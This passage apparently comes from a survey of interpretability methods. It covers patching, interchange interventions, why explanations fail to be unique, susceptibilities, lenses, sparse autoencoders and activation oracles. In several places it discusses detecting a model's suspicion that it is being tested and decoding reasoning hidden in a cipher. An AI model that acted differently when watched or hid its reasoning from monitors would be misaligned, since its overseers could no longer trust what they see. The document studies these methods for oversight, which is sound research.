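Investigators can also patch in the other direction by copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe restoring a clean value as a test of whether a component is sufficient, and inserting a corrupted one as a test of whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when either of two pathways can produce the answer, because restoring one pathway brings the answer back, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

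### Latent reasoning models

Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to latent reasoning models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Such a model feeds an internal vector, called a latent thought, back into itself as the next input instead of writing its intermediate steps as text. Since there is no written reasoning to inspect, researchers have looked for recognisable patterns in the vectors.

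The study covered two designs, Coconut and CODI, both built on GPT-2 small. Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent thoughts during training, while CODI trains latent thoughts to compress a written explanation. The researchers trained separate models to follow links through a graph and to solve arithmetic word problems.

Earlier work had interpreted a pattern in each of the two designs, Coconut and CODI, as a reasoning mechanism. On the graph task, Coconut seemed to search breadth-first, giving probability to several possible next nodes and then concentrating it on those that led to the target. On arithmetic, CODI seemed to use its latent thoughts as a scratchpad, because translating them into tokens often produced correct intermediate results.

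Aswal and colleagues compared these models with four controls:

- A "pause" model had Coconut's format and training schedule, but fixed learned tokens took the place of the vectors fed back.
- A second version of Coconut kept the feedback but had a disrupted training schedule, which drew 30% of its examples from other stages.
- An ordinary GPT-2 had no training on either task.
- Another GPT-2 learned to write its reasoning out.

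The pause model reproduced Coconut's search pattern without feedback. The disrupted Coconut kept the feedback but showed the opposite pattern, with probability on the relevant nodes starting high and then falling. On arithmetic, the pause model's thoughts matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. In every model, the match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the correct steps quickly worsened after the first steps. These patterns are not evidence for the mechanisms researchers inferred from them.

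The researchers then removed the latent thoughts at test time:

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Removing Coconut's thoughts barely changed its accuracy on the graph task, where they had looked most like a search, but reduced its accuracy on arithmetic by more than three quarters. The disrupted Coconut did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, perhaps because it had more practice writing out the steps under its mixed schedule.

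In the patching experiments, restoring the latent thoughts recovered none of the clean output on the graph task. On arithmetic, restoring all of them together recovered more than restoring any other part of the input in CODI and both versions of Coconut, even though the prompt remained corrupted. This includes the disrupted Coconut, which had been more accurate without its thoughts. A signal can therefore strongly influence a model even if the model can manage without it.

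Finally, the researchers identified the directions within each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive, then removed or amplified them. On arithmetic, removing these directions reduced every model's accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On the graph task, removing them was harmless, but strongly amplifying them changed the answers of Coconut and the pause model more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts have varying degrees of influence, depending on the model and task, so the categories "used" and "bypassed" are too crude.

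The arithmetic results support this well. The graph results are less convincing, because the amplification went up to a factor of 100. If the answer changes under such strong amplification, the direction can affect it, but may not do so at its ordinary strength. Most of the evidence also comes from small models that each learned a single task.

### Interchange interventions

Patching can show that a site matters, but a full explanation also includes what the network computes there. To test such an explanation, investigators write it as an algorithm with named variables and check whether the network responds to changes the same way the algorithm does.

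Suppose a network receives two pairs of symbols and must say "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm computes a variable *left* (does the first pair match?), computes a variable *right* (does the second?), and answers "yes" if the two are equal. An interchange intervention tests the first variable using two inputs:

- The base input is AA BB. Both variables are true, so the answer is "yes".
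- The source input is CD EE, for which *left* is false.

If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes *left* from the source, it compares false with true and answers "no". The investigator makes the corresponding change in the network, copying over the part of the source activation that supposedly stores *left*. If the network also answers "no", the swap counts as a success. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed:

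$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree}}{\text{all swaps}}$$

For a yes-or-no task like this one, guessing gives about 50%.

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so investigators often convert the activation into new coordinates using an alignment map, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. A common procedure, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. A high rate of agreement may therefore reflect the flexibility of the map as well as the workings of the network.

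### Thousands of perfect explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of one network can pass such tests. They chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately.

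The researchers tried two approaches. In one, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then assigned logic gates to the neurons in each circuit. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could hold the algorithm's variables.

| What the researchers looked for | Criterion | Perfect results |
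|---|---|---|
| A circuit that computes XOR | No errors when run alone | 85 circuits |
| A reading of its neurons as logic gates | Consistent with every activation | About 536 per circuit on average |
| An algorithm that the network implements | IIA of 100% | Both of the two they tested |
| A location for the algorithm's variables | IIA of 100% | 159 for the two algorithms together |

The first approach alone produced 45,543 explanations. That number is too high as a measure of disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations. But two different algorithms also achieved perfect scores on the same network, so a perfect score can't identify the right one.

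Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

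Smaller searches of language models also find alternatives, though nobody can search a whole model exhaustively. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small models questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. He patched in the values of twelve neurons from the simpler question about the film's main character, which often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone, so no single set among the twelve was indispensable.

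Different circuits can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but they worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method seemed to be selecting different parts of one redundant mechanism. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

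### Alignment maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves that task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that each layer retains all the information in the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order.

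If an activation identifies the whole input, a complicated enough map can calculate any variable of the algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whatever activation makes the network give the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

The researchers also trained such maps. In one task, a model reads about two people and must name the one who receives an object. With nonlinear maps, a simple algorithm for this task reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, it came close to 100% on the 410-million-weight model only after that model was fully trained. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data. In another experiment, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50%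 even with nonlinear maps.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why explanations fail to be unique. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, as when many different probes fit the same labelled examples. This requires limits on which explanations are admissible. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so researchers need to ask more searching questions about the network.

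Allowing only linear alignment maps would rule out the perfect scores on random networks. This restriction also has some empirical support, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks sometimes store information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it.

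Linear maps can also produce false explanations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose that the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that the number direction is −1 for both, which gives a singular verb. An investigator now swaps the component along the diagonal between the two:

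$$(-3,\,-1) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\,2)$$

The first coordinate is gender and the second is grammatical number. Replacing "man" with "woman" along this diagonal moves the second coordinate from −1 to 2, so the verb becomes plural. This happens because the map has combined a direction the model ignores with one it uses, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. The researchers found features of this kind in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

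A more specific intervention would expose the mistake, because changing the gender neuron alone has no effect on the verb. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an even simpler example for overdetermination. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing one node changes nothing, so a circuit with only A, a circuit with only B and a circuit with both all predict the normal outputs perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because A and B are equally small. Forcing one node to 1 while the input is 0 does:

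| Explanation | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result. When at least one candidate is exactly right, additional interventions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and two pathways may be redundant on some inputs but not on others. If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them.

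Some researchers don't require an explanation to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a network, however, may differ on a test nobody has run, as Moore's machines can.

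How much it matters which explanation is correct depends on the purpose. An investigator who wants to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested can accept any explanation that produces an intervention that works on new prompts, and can test directly whether it does. But if the investigator wants to know whether the model suspects a test when given an unfamiliar kind of prompt, two explanations with perfect scores on earlier prompts may give opposite answers.

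## Perturbing the training data and measuring how components respond

Probes and interchange interventions both start from a variable that somebody has already named. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that starts from the network's responses instead. They borrowed a definition from condensed matter physics, in which internal structure is whatever causes the pattern in a system's responses to outside disturbances. A physicist can study a magnet by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the change in magnetisation per unit of field, called the magnetic susceptibility. For a language model, Baker and colleagues replaced the field with a small change in the training data, and the magnetisation with a measurement on one part of the network.

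### Measuring one response

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a component, such as one attention head. Let $w^*$ stand for the trained weights of the whole network.
2. Define an observable, a number that depends on the weights. Baker and colleagues use $\phi(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$, where only the component's weights may differ from $w^*$. $L$ is the average loss on ordinary training text, and the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
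3. Replace a small fraction $h$ of the training text with another kind, such as computer code. The average loss becomes $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on code minus the loss on ordinary text.
4. Find how much the average value of $\phi$ changes per unit of $h$.

The average in the last step runs over many possible settings of the weights. The method borrows from Bayesian statistics and gives each setting near $w^*$ a probability:

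$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The product $n\beta$ sets how strongly the first term favours settings with low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how close the second term keeps the settings to the trained weights.

Shifting the data multiplies the probability of each setting by $\exp(-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w))$, which is roughly $1 - n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)$ when $h$ is small. Settings that are bad at code become less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ falls. Working this out to first order and dividing by $n\beta h$ gives the susceptibility:

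$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L) = -\big(\langle \phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)$$

The angle brackets denote averages under the original data, so the investigator doesn't have to retrain the network. A sampler starts at the trained weights $w^*$. Each step moves the weights slightly to lower the loss, adds random noise and pulls them back towards $w^*$. The investigator records $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ during sampling and computes their covariance.

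Suppose four samples of a head's weights give $\phi$ = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and $\Delta L$ = 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The average product is 0.001, and the product of the averages is 0.025 × 0.03 = 0.00075. The susceptibility is therefore 0.00075 − 0.001 = −0.00025.

### Negative and positive values

In this example, changes to the head that worsen predictions of ordinary text worsen predictions of code even more. The head presumably helps to predict code, and Baker and colleagues say that it "expresses" the pattern. A positive value means that such changes worsen predictions of code less than predictions of ordinary text, or even improve predictions of code. Baker and colleagues interpret this as suppression, in which the head favours other continuations.

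The same calculation works for a single token in its context, with $\Delta L$ as the loss on that token minus the average loss. One first-layer head had positive values for "to" in ordinary sentences from scientific papers, but negative values where "to" was part of a typesetting command. The sign can therefore depend on how a token is used as well as on which token it is.

Before analysing the values, the researchers subtract each head's average over all the sampled tokens. A positive value may then mean only that the head helps less with this token than with most others. A dataset's susceptibility also depends on how much the dataset differs from the ordinary training text, so a larger value for code than for legal text doesn't by itself show that a head matters more for code.

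### Reading a response matrix

Repeating the measurement for several kinds of text and several components gives a response matrix. Principal component analysis then looks for the combination of columns that varies most across the rows, then for the combination that varies most among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Take three kinds of text and two heads, with invented susceptibilities in thousandths:

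| Text | Head A | Head B | A minus its mean | B minus its mean | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| Law | −3 | −3 | −5 | −4 | −9 | −1 |
| Email | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The two centred columns have equal variance, so there is no need to rescale them. Multiplying the centred matrix $X$ by its transpose gives

$$X^\top X = \begin{bmatrix} 42 & 39 \\ 39 & 42 \end{bmatrix}$$

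Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 81 and 3. The first principal component is the sum of the two heads' responses and accounts for 81/84, or 96.4%, of the variance. It separates code from law, to which both heads respond in the same way. The second component is the difference between their responses and accounts for the other 3.6%. It separates email from the rest. An investigator who discarded the second component as too small would miss the only difference between the heads.

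Any two positively correlated columns with equal variance give these same two directions, so here only the percentages and the scores of the texts are informative. With more heads, the directions also depend on the data and can show which heads belong together.

### The induction circuit in a small transformer

Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. They used single tokens as rows, with 20,000 from each dataset, and analysed each layer separately.

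| | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 95.34% | 1.83% | 0.73% |
| Second layer | 99.14% | 0.39% | 0.11% |

The first component has similar weights on all heads and mostly separates the starts of words from their ends. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects how the model divides text into words. But part of it may come from their estimator, which averages $\phi$ over samples in which only one head's weights vary and $\Delta L$ over samples in which all the weights vary. The average of $\Delta L$ is the same for every head, so it adds a shared pattern to all the columns.

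The second component separates the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences, from the other heads. If a text contains "Prior Art" and later "Prior", the circuit raises the probability of "Art". Earlier ablation experiments had identified five of this model's heads as part of the circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second. All five had positive weights in the second component, and the other eleven heads had negative weights. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so an exact match in both layers is unlikely to be chance. The circuit also appeared in the second component of three more models trained from different random starting points.

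The third component is less clear. Earlier work had linked three of its five positively weighted heads to closing brackets, but the researchers could not explain the role of a fourth.

The circuit accounts for only 0.39% of the variance in the second layer. Its weights were stable when the researchers drew new tokens ten times, but this checks only the choice of tokens, not the noise from sampling the network's weights. For the heads they compared, susceptibilities hardly correlated with the change in loss after ablating them. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the method adds new information, but a very noisy measurement would also correlate weakly.

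Retraining provides a better test. If $\chi$ converts a change in the data $dh$ into a change in the observables $d\mu$, its pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square) converts a desired change in the observables into a change in the data:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^\dagger d\mu$$

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used this to choose new weights for the training tokens of the same small model. Giving more weight to the tokens that the second component associates with induction made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The second component therefore identifies data that affect how the circuit develops, as the theory predicts.

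### Clusters of similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and searched for groups of tokens instead of a few components. They measured how every attention head responded to 780,000 tokens in context and removed the response that all heads share. They then linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar responses and found 510 groups with many links inside and few leading out.

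Many of these clusters group tokens by role rather than spelling. The slash falls into different clusters depending on whether it divides numbers, separates parts of a date or belongs to a web address. "Will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model proposed a name for each cluster, and the researchers checked the names by hand. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

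Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at a time. These features matched 259 of the clusters (50.8%), even though they came from a different model, Pythia-70M. The match is evidence that the two methods don't produce only artefacts, but both may be biased towards patterns that are easy to see in individual tokens. Most of the clusters concern punctuation, grammar, code or mathematical notation.

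The theory of Gordon and colleagues predicts that tokens cluster when they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned to respond to those reasons. They cite *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) for evidence that the responses are small at the start of training and grow as the model learns. An untrained network is a natural null model here, and the small early responses suggest that the text alone does not produce the clusters.

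When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the responses in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the 510 clusters stayed much better separated than random groups of tokens. But when they ran a new search in each larger model, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, or that the models respond to so many patterns that the groups blur together. If so, the method finds fewer clusters in models that respond to more patterns.

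### A reward model with nine billion parameters

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, which they had trained as a reward model. Developers use a reward model's scores for answers to train other models. This one gave higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. They used a benchmark in which each question has a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer is longer or more elaborately styled on the "easy" questions, and the wrong answer is on the "hard" ones.

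They used the losses on the easy, normal and hard questions as observables, rather than the loss when a single component varies. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs would affect these three losses, then calculated a weighting of the pairs that was predicted to make the model worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. Retraining with those weights raised accuracy on hard questions from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered accuracy on easy questions from 87.6% to 73.6%, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

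The retrained model also did much worse on easy questions that test whether it prefers a helpful answer to a needless refusal. The researchers traced much of this decline to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs' original weights reversed about two thirds of it. The method therefore linked a change in behaviour to particular training data, and the researchers could check that link by retraining. It did not show which parts of the network produced the preference for length, because the observables were not tied to any part. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends the approach beyond language.

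Measuring components is expensive because each needs its own samples. For $m$ components and $k$ datasets, Baker and colleagues estimate the time as

$$m\,C\,(T + kF)$$

where $C$ is the number of samples, on the order of 100, $T$ is the time for one training step, and $F$ is the time for running the model once without training.

| Model | Observables | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3-million-parameter transformer | 16 attention heads | 16 A100 GPUs for 50 hours, for four training runs |
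| Pythia-410M | 384 attention heads | About $2,000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 attention heads | About $5,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Benchmark losses | About 2,000 B200 GPU-hours |

Wang and colleagues reused the weights from the 9B model to retrain a 27B model of the same family, without measuring any new susceptibilities. The 27B model's accuracy on hard questions rose by 13.6 percentage points. The gain was only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

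### Choices that remain with the investigator

The method requires a list of components and a collection of text, but no labels. Attention heads are convenient components because the architecture defines them, but a head that does several unrelated jobs gives a mixed response.

The choice of texts limits what the matrix can show. When Baker and colleagues shifted the data towards general web pages, which resemble the training text, the heads responded weakly and almost identically. Code and legal text separated the heads better. An investigator looking for a model's suspicion of being tested would need passages whose continuation depends on whether someone is running a test. The matrix might then group those passages without anyone labelling them. In L*, counterexamples add new tests during the search, but here the collection of texts stays the same unless the investigator changes it.

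People also supply the names for components. To interpret the principal components, Baker and colleagues counted how often the most extreme tokens fitted six patterns they had defined, including induction patterns and closing brackets. They already knew the induction circuit from ablation, so their result shows that the method can recover a known circuit without using its name. This is a weaker result than finding an unknown circuit. The clusters in Pythia-14M are closer to a discovery because nobody had listed them beforehand.

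### Small changes and approximate samples

A susceptibility is a derivative, so it predicts the effect of a very small change in the data, but Wang and colleagues made large changes. Their formula gave 5.3% of the training pairs a negative weight, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They say that such a large change worked empirically, but that the theory does not guarantee it.

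The theory also describes an average over weight settings that nobody can compute exactly, and Baker and colleagues call the quality of their sampling the main limitation. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined the same kind of sampler in Pythia-1B. At standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer represented the trained network. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on where the samples fell. They were estimating a related quantity, how tightly the loss constrains each component, but susceptibilities depend on the same kind of samples.

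They also found a group of eight heads that could stand in for one another. A head's Fisher trace measures how sharply the predictions change as its weights move. Over training, the sum of the eight heads' individual traces correlated with the sum of their individual ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of ablating all eight together (0.03). Baker and colleagues' observable also varies one head at a time, so it may miss a function that several heads share.

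Even an exact average might not match what training does. Wang and Murfet assume, as an explicit hypothesis, that ordinary training tends to find solutions with high probability under the Bayesian distribution. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, objects that the framework does not address whether a response is reproducible when training continues. Truong measured this for a different disturbance, a temporary increase in the penalty on large weights, in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. After 500 more steps, repeated runs from the same checkpoint differed much less than runs from different checkpoints, but the agreement between repeated runs weakened over longer periods.

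## Translating activations into words without naming a variable first

Susceptibilities can group passages of text without labels, but someone still has to name the groups. Other methods turn an activation directly into words, so the investigator starts with a suggested description and doesn't need a hypothesis first. The description can still be wrong, and each method limits what the words can express.

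### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes a model's final step, including the matrix $W$ that produces the logits, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_l)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and "softmax" converts scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The method needs no labels or training, but it assumes the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and it can describe an activation only in single tokens.

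In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried the lens on a 70-billion-parameter model they had trained to write its chain of thought in ROT-13. This cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". The model still answered in plain English. Each of the 50 questions took several steps to answer. For example, the model had to name the capital of the state where the writer of *Silent Spring* was born. While the model was spelling out an encoded word, the lens often ranked the English word first, most reliably around layer 58 of 80.

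To recover whole passages without using the cipher, Fang and Marks took the top token at each step from layer 58 and dropped repeats and low-scoring tokens. A small language model then turned the rest into a readable paragraph. One raw transcript contains the words "next need find out where Roosevelt was born". Dropping low-scoring tokens clearly improved the match with the true reasoning, while averaging over nearby layers hardly helped.

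The result partly reflects how Fang and Marks made the model. It originally reasoned in English and learned the cipher through light fine-tuning on translated text, so its middle layers could keep representing English words. They warn that a code that emerges during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly.

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which corrects for the change of coordinates between layers. The researchers calculated how a small change to an activation shifts the last-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix $J_l$ per layer. The Jacobian lens is then

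$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

If $J_l$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging favours words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For instance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they show the next token in the last few. The basic version also has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

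### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders learn their own list of parts instead of borrowing the vocabulary. Training looks for directions $d_i$ and, for every activation $h$, strengths $f_i \geq 0$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. The method assumes superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

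If three features have directions 120° apart in a plane, the directions add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all give the same activation. The autoencoder's penalty selects (1, 0, 0) because its total is the smallest. If the network had activated the features with strengths (2, 1, 1), the autoencoder would give the wrong strengths and still reconstruct the activation perfectly.

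Sparse autoencoders are not trained to find directions that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a person or a model names each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If a label names something that merely accompanies the real feature, it can predict those inputs well but may fail on new data. Sparse autoencoders also miss some concepts, particularly those that are rare in their training text.

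### Neurons, directions or larger shapes

Researchers disagree about the right unit for reading an activation. Superposition would explain why single neurons make poor units; sparse autoencoders use directions instead. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire explain their move from sparse autoencoders to geometric structure, meaning the shapes that related activations form.

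Suppose a network stores the hour of the day as a position on a circle. A sparse autoencoder might cover the circle with twelve directions, each active near one hour. All twelve hour labels would be correct, but the list would not show that eleven is next to twelve, or that the network can add three hours by rotating the circle a quarter turn. The belief states in small transformers pose a similar problem, since they fill a triangle that no single direction describes.

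Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens supports measuring directions. The lens gives one direction for each vocabulary token, and the "J-space" contains the activations that can be made by adding a small number of these directions with non-negative strengths. When the researchers suppressed the J-space part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex internal reasoning. However, a vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so the same activation has many decompositions, as in the example with three features. The researchers also have to choose how many directions to allow at once, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

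Most of the public discussion concerned a different claim, that the J-space resembles the "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes selected information widely available in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities. *J-Space* (2026) is a more sceptical article about what the work adds to earlier studies that had already traced hidden reasoning and planned rhymes in a Claude model. The choice of unit depends on what the investigator wants to do, not on this comparison. A direction may be enough to suppress one concept, but finding out how the network adds hours requires the circle.

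### Activation oracles

Investigators can also put the whole activation into another language model and ask about it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer such questions. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after an early layer the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

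$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Training then rewards correct answers, so the researchers need to know the correct answer to each question. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a system prompt, others were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and the rest asked for up to 20 tokens just before or after the activation. All the answers came from the text or its existing labels.

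There are no such labels for a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, so the oracle has to generalise from facts about text to facts about the model. This sometimes works. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered some secrets that researchers had trained into other models.

The question put to an oracle can itself suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli (2026) tested four oracles on models with a secret word. The oracles were more accurate, and their confidence was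 more informative, when they scored a list of candidate words than when they wrote freely. As with expected information gain, this helps only if the true answer is on the investigator's list.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, replaced the known answer with a test that needs no labels. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The process has four steps:

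1. The target model reads some text. The researchers take its activation $h$ at one token in one layer and rescale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation, scaled up, takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbaliser writes an explanation $z$, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer under study, reads $z$. A learned linear map plus a constant turns its final activation into an estimate of $h$, written $AR(z)$.
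4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

To make this error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. The fraction of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

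Two untrained copies cannot do this, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the four or five features of each text snippet that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

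The main phase uses no summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it samples the words of its explanation at random, and the error cannot be differentiated through that sampling. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

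An NLA does not need anyone to name a variable, but the warm start trains it to mention certain kinds of things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries used for this introduce unknown biases. Without the summaries, some early runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up, so the reconstruction objective does not produce readable English on its own. In the finished systems, paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on their ordinary meaning and not on a private code.

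### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

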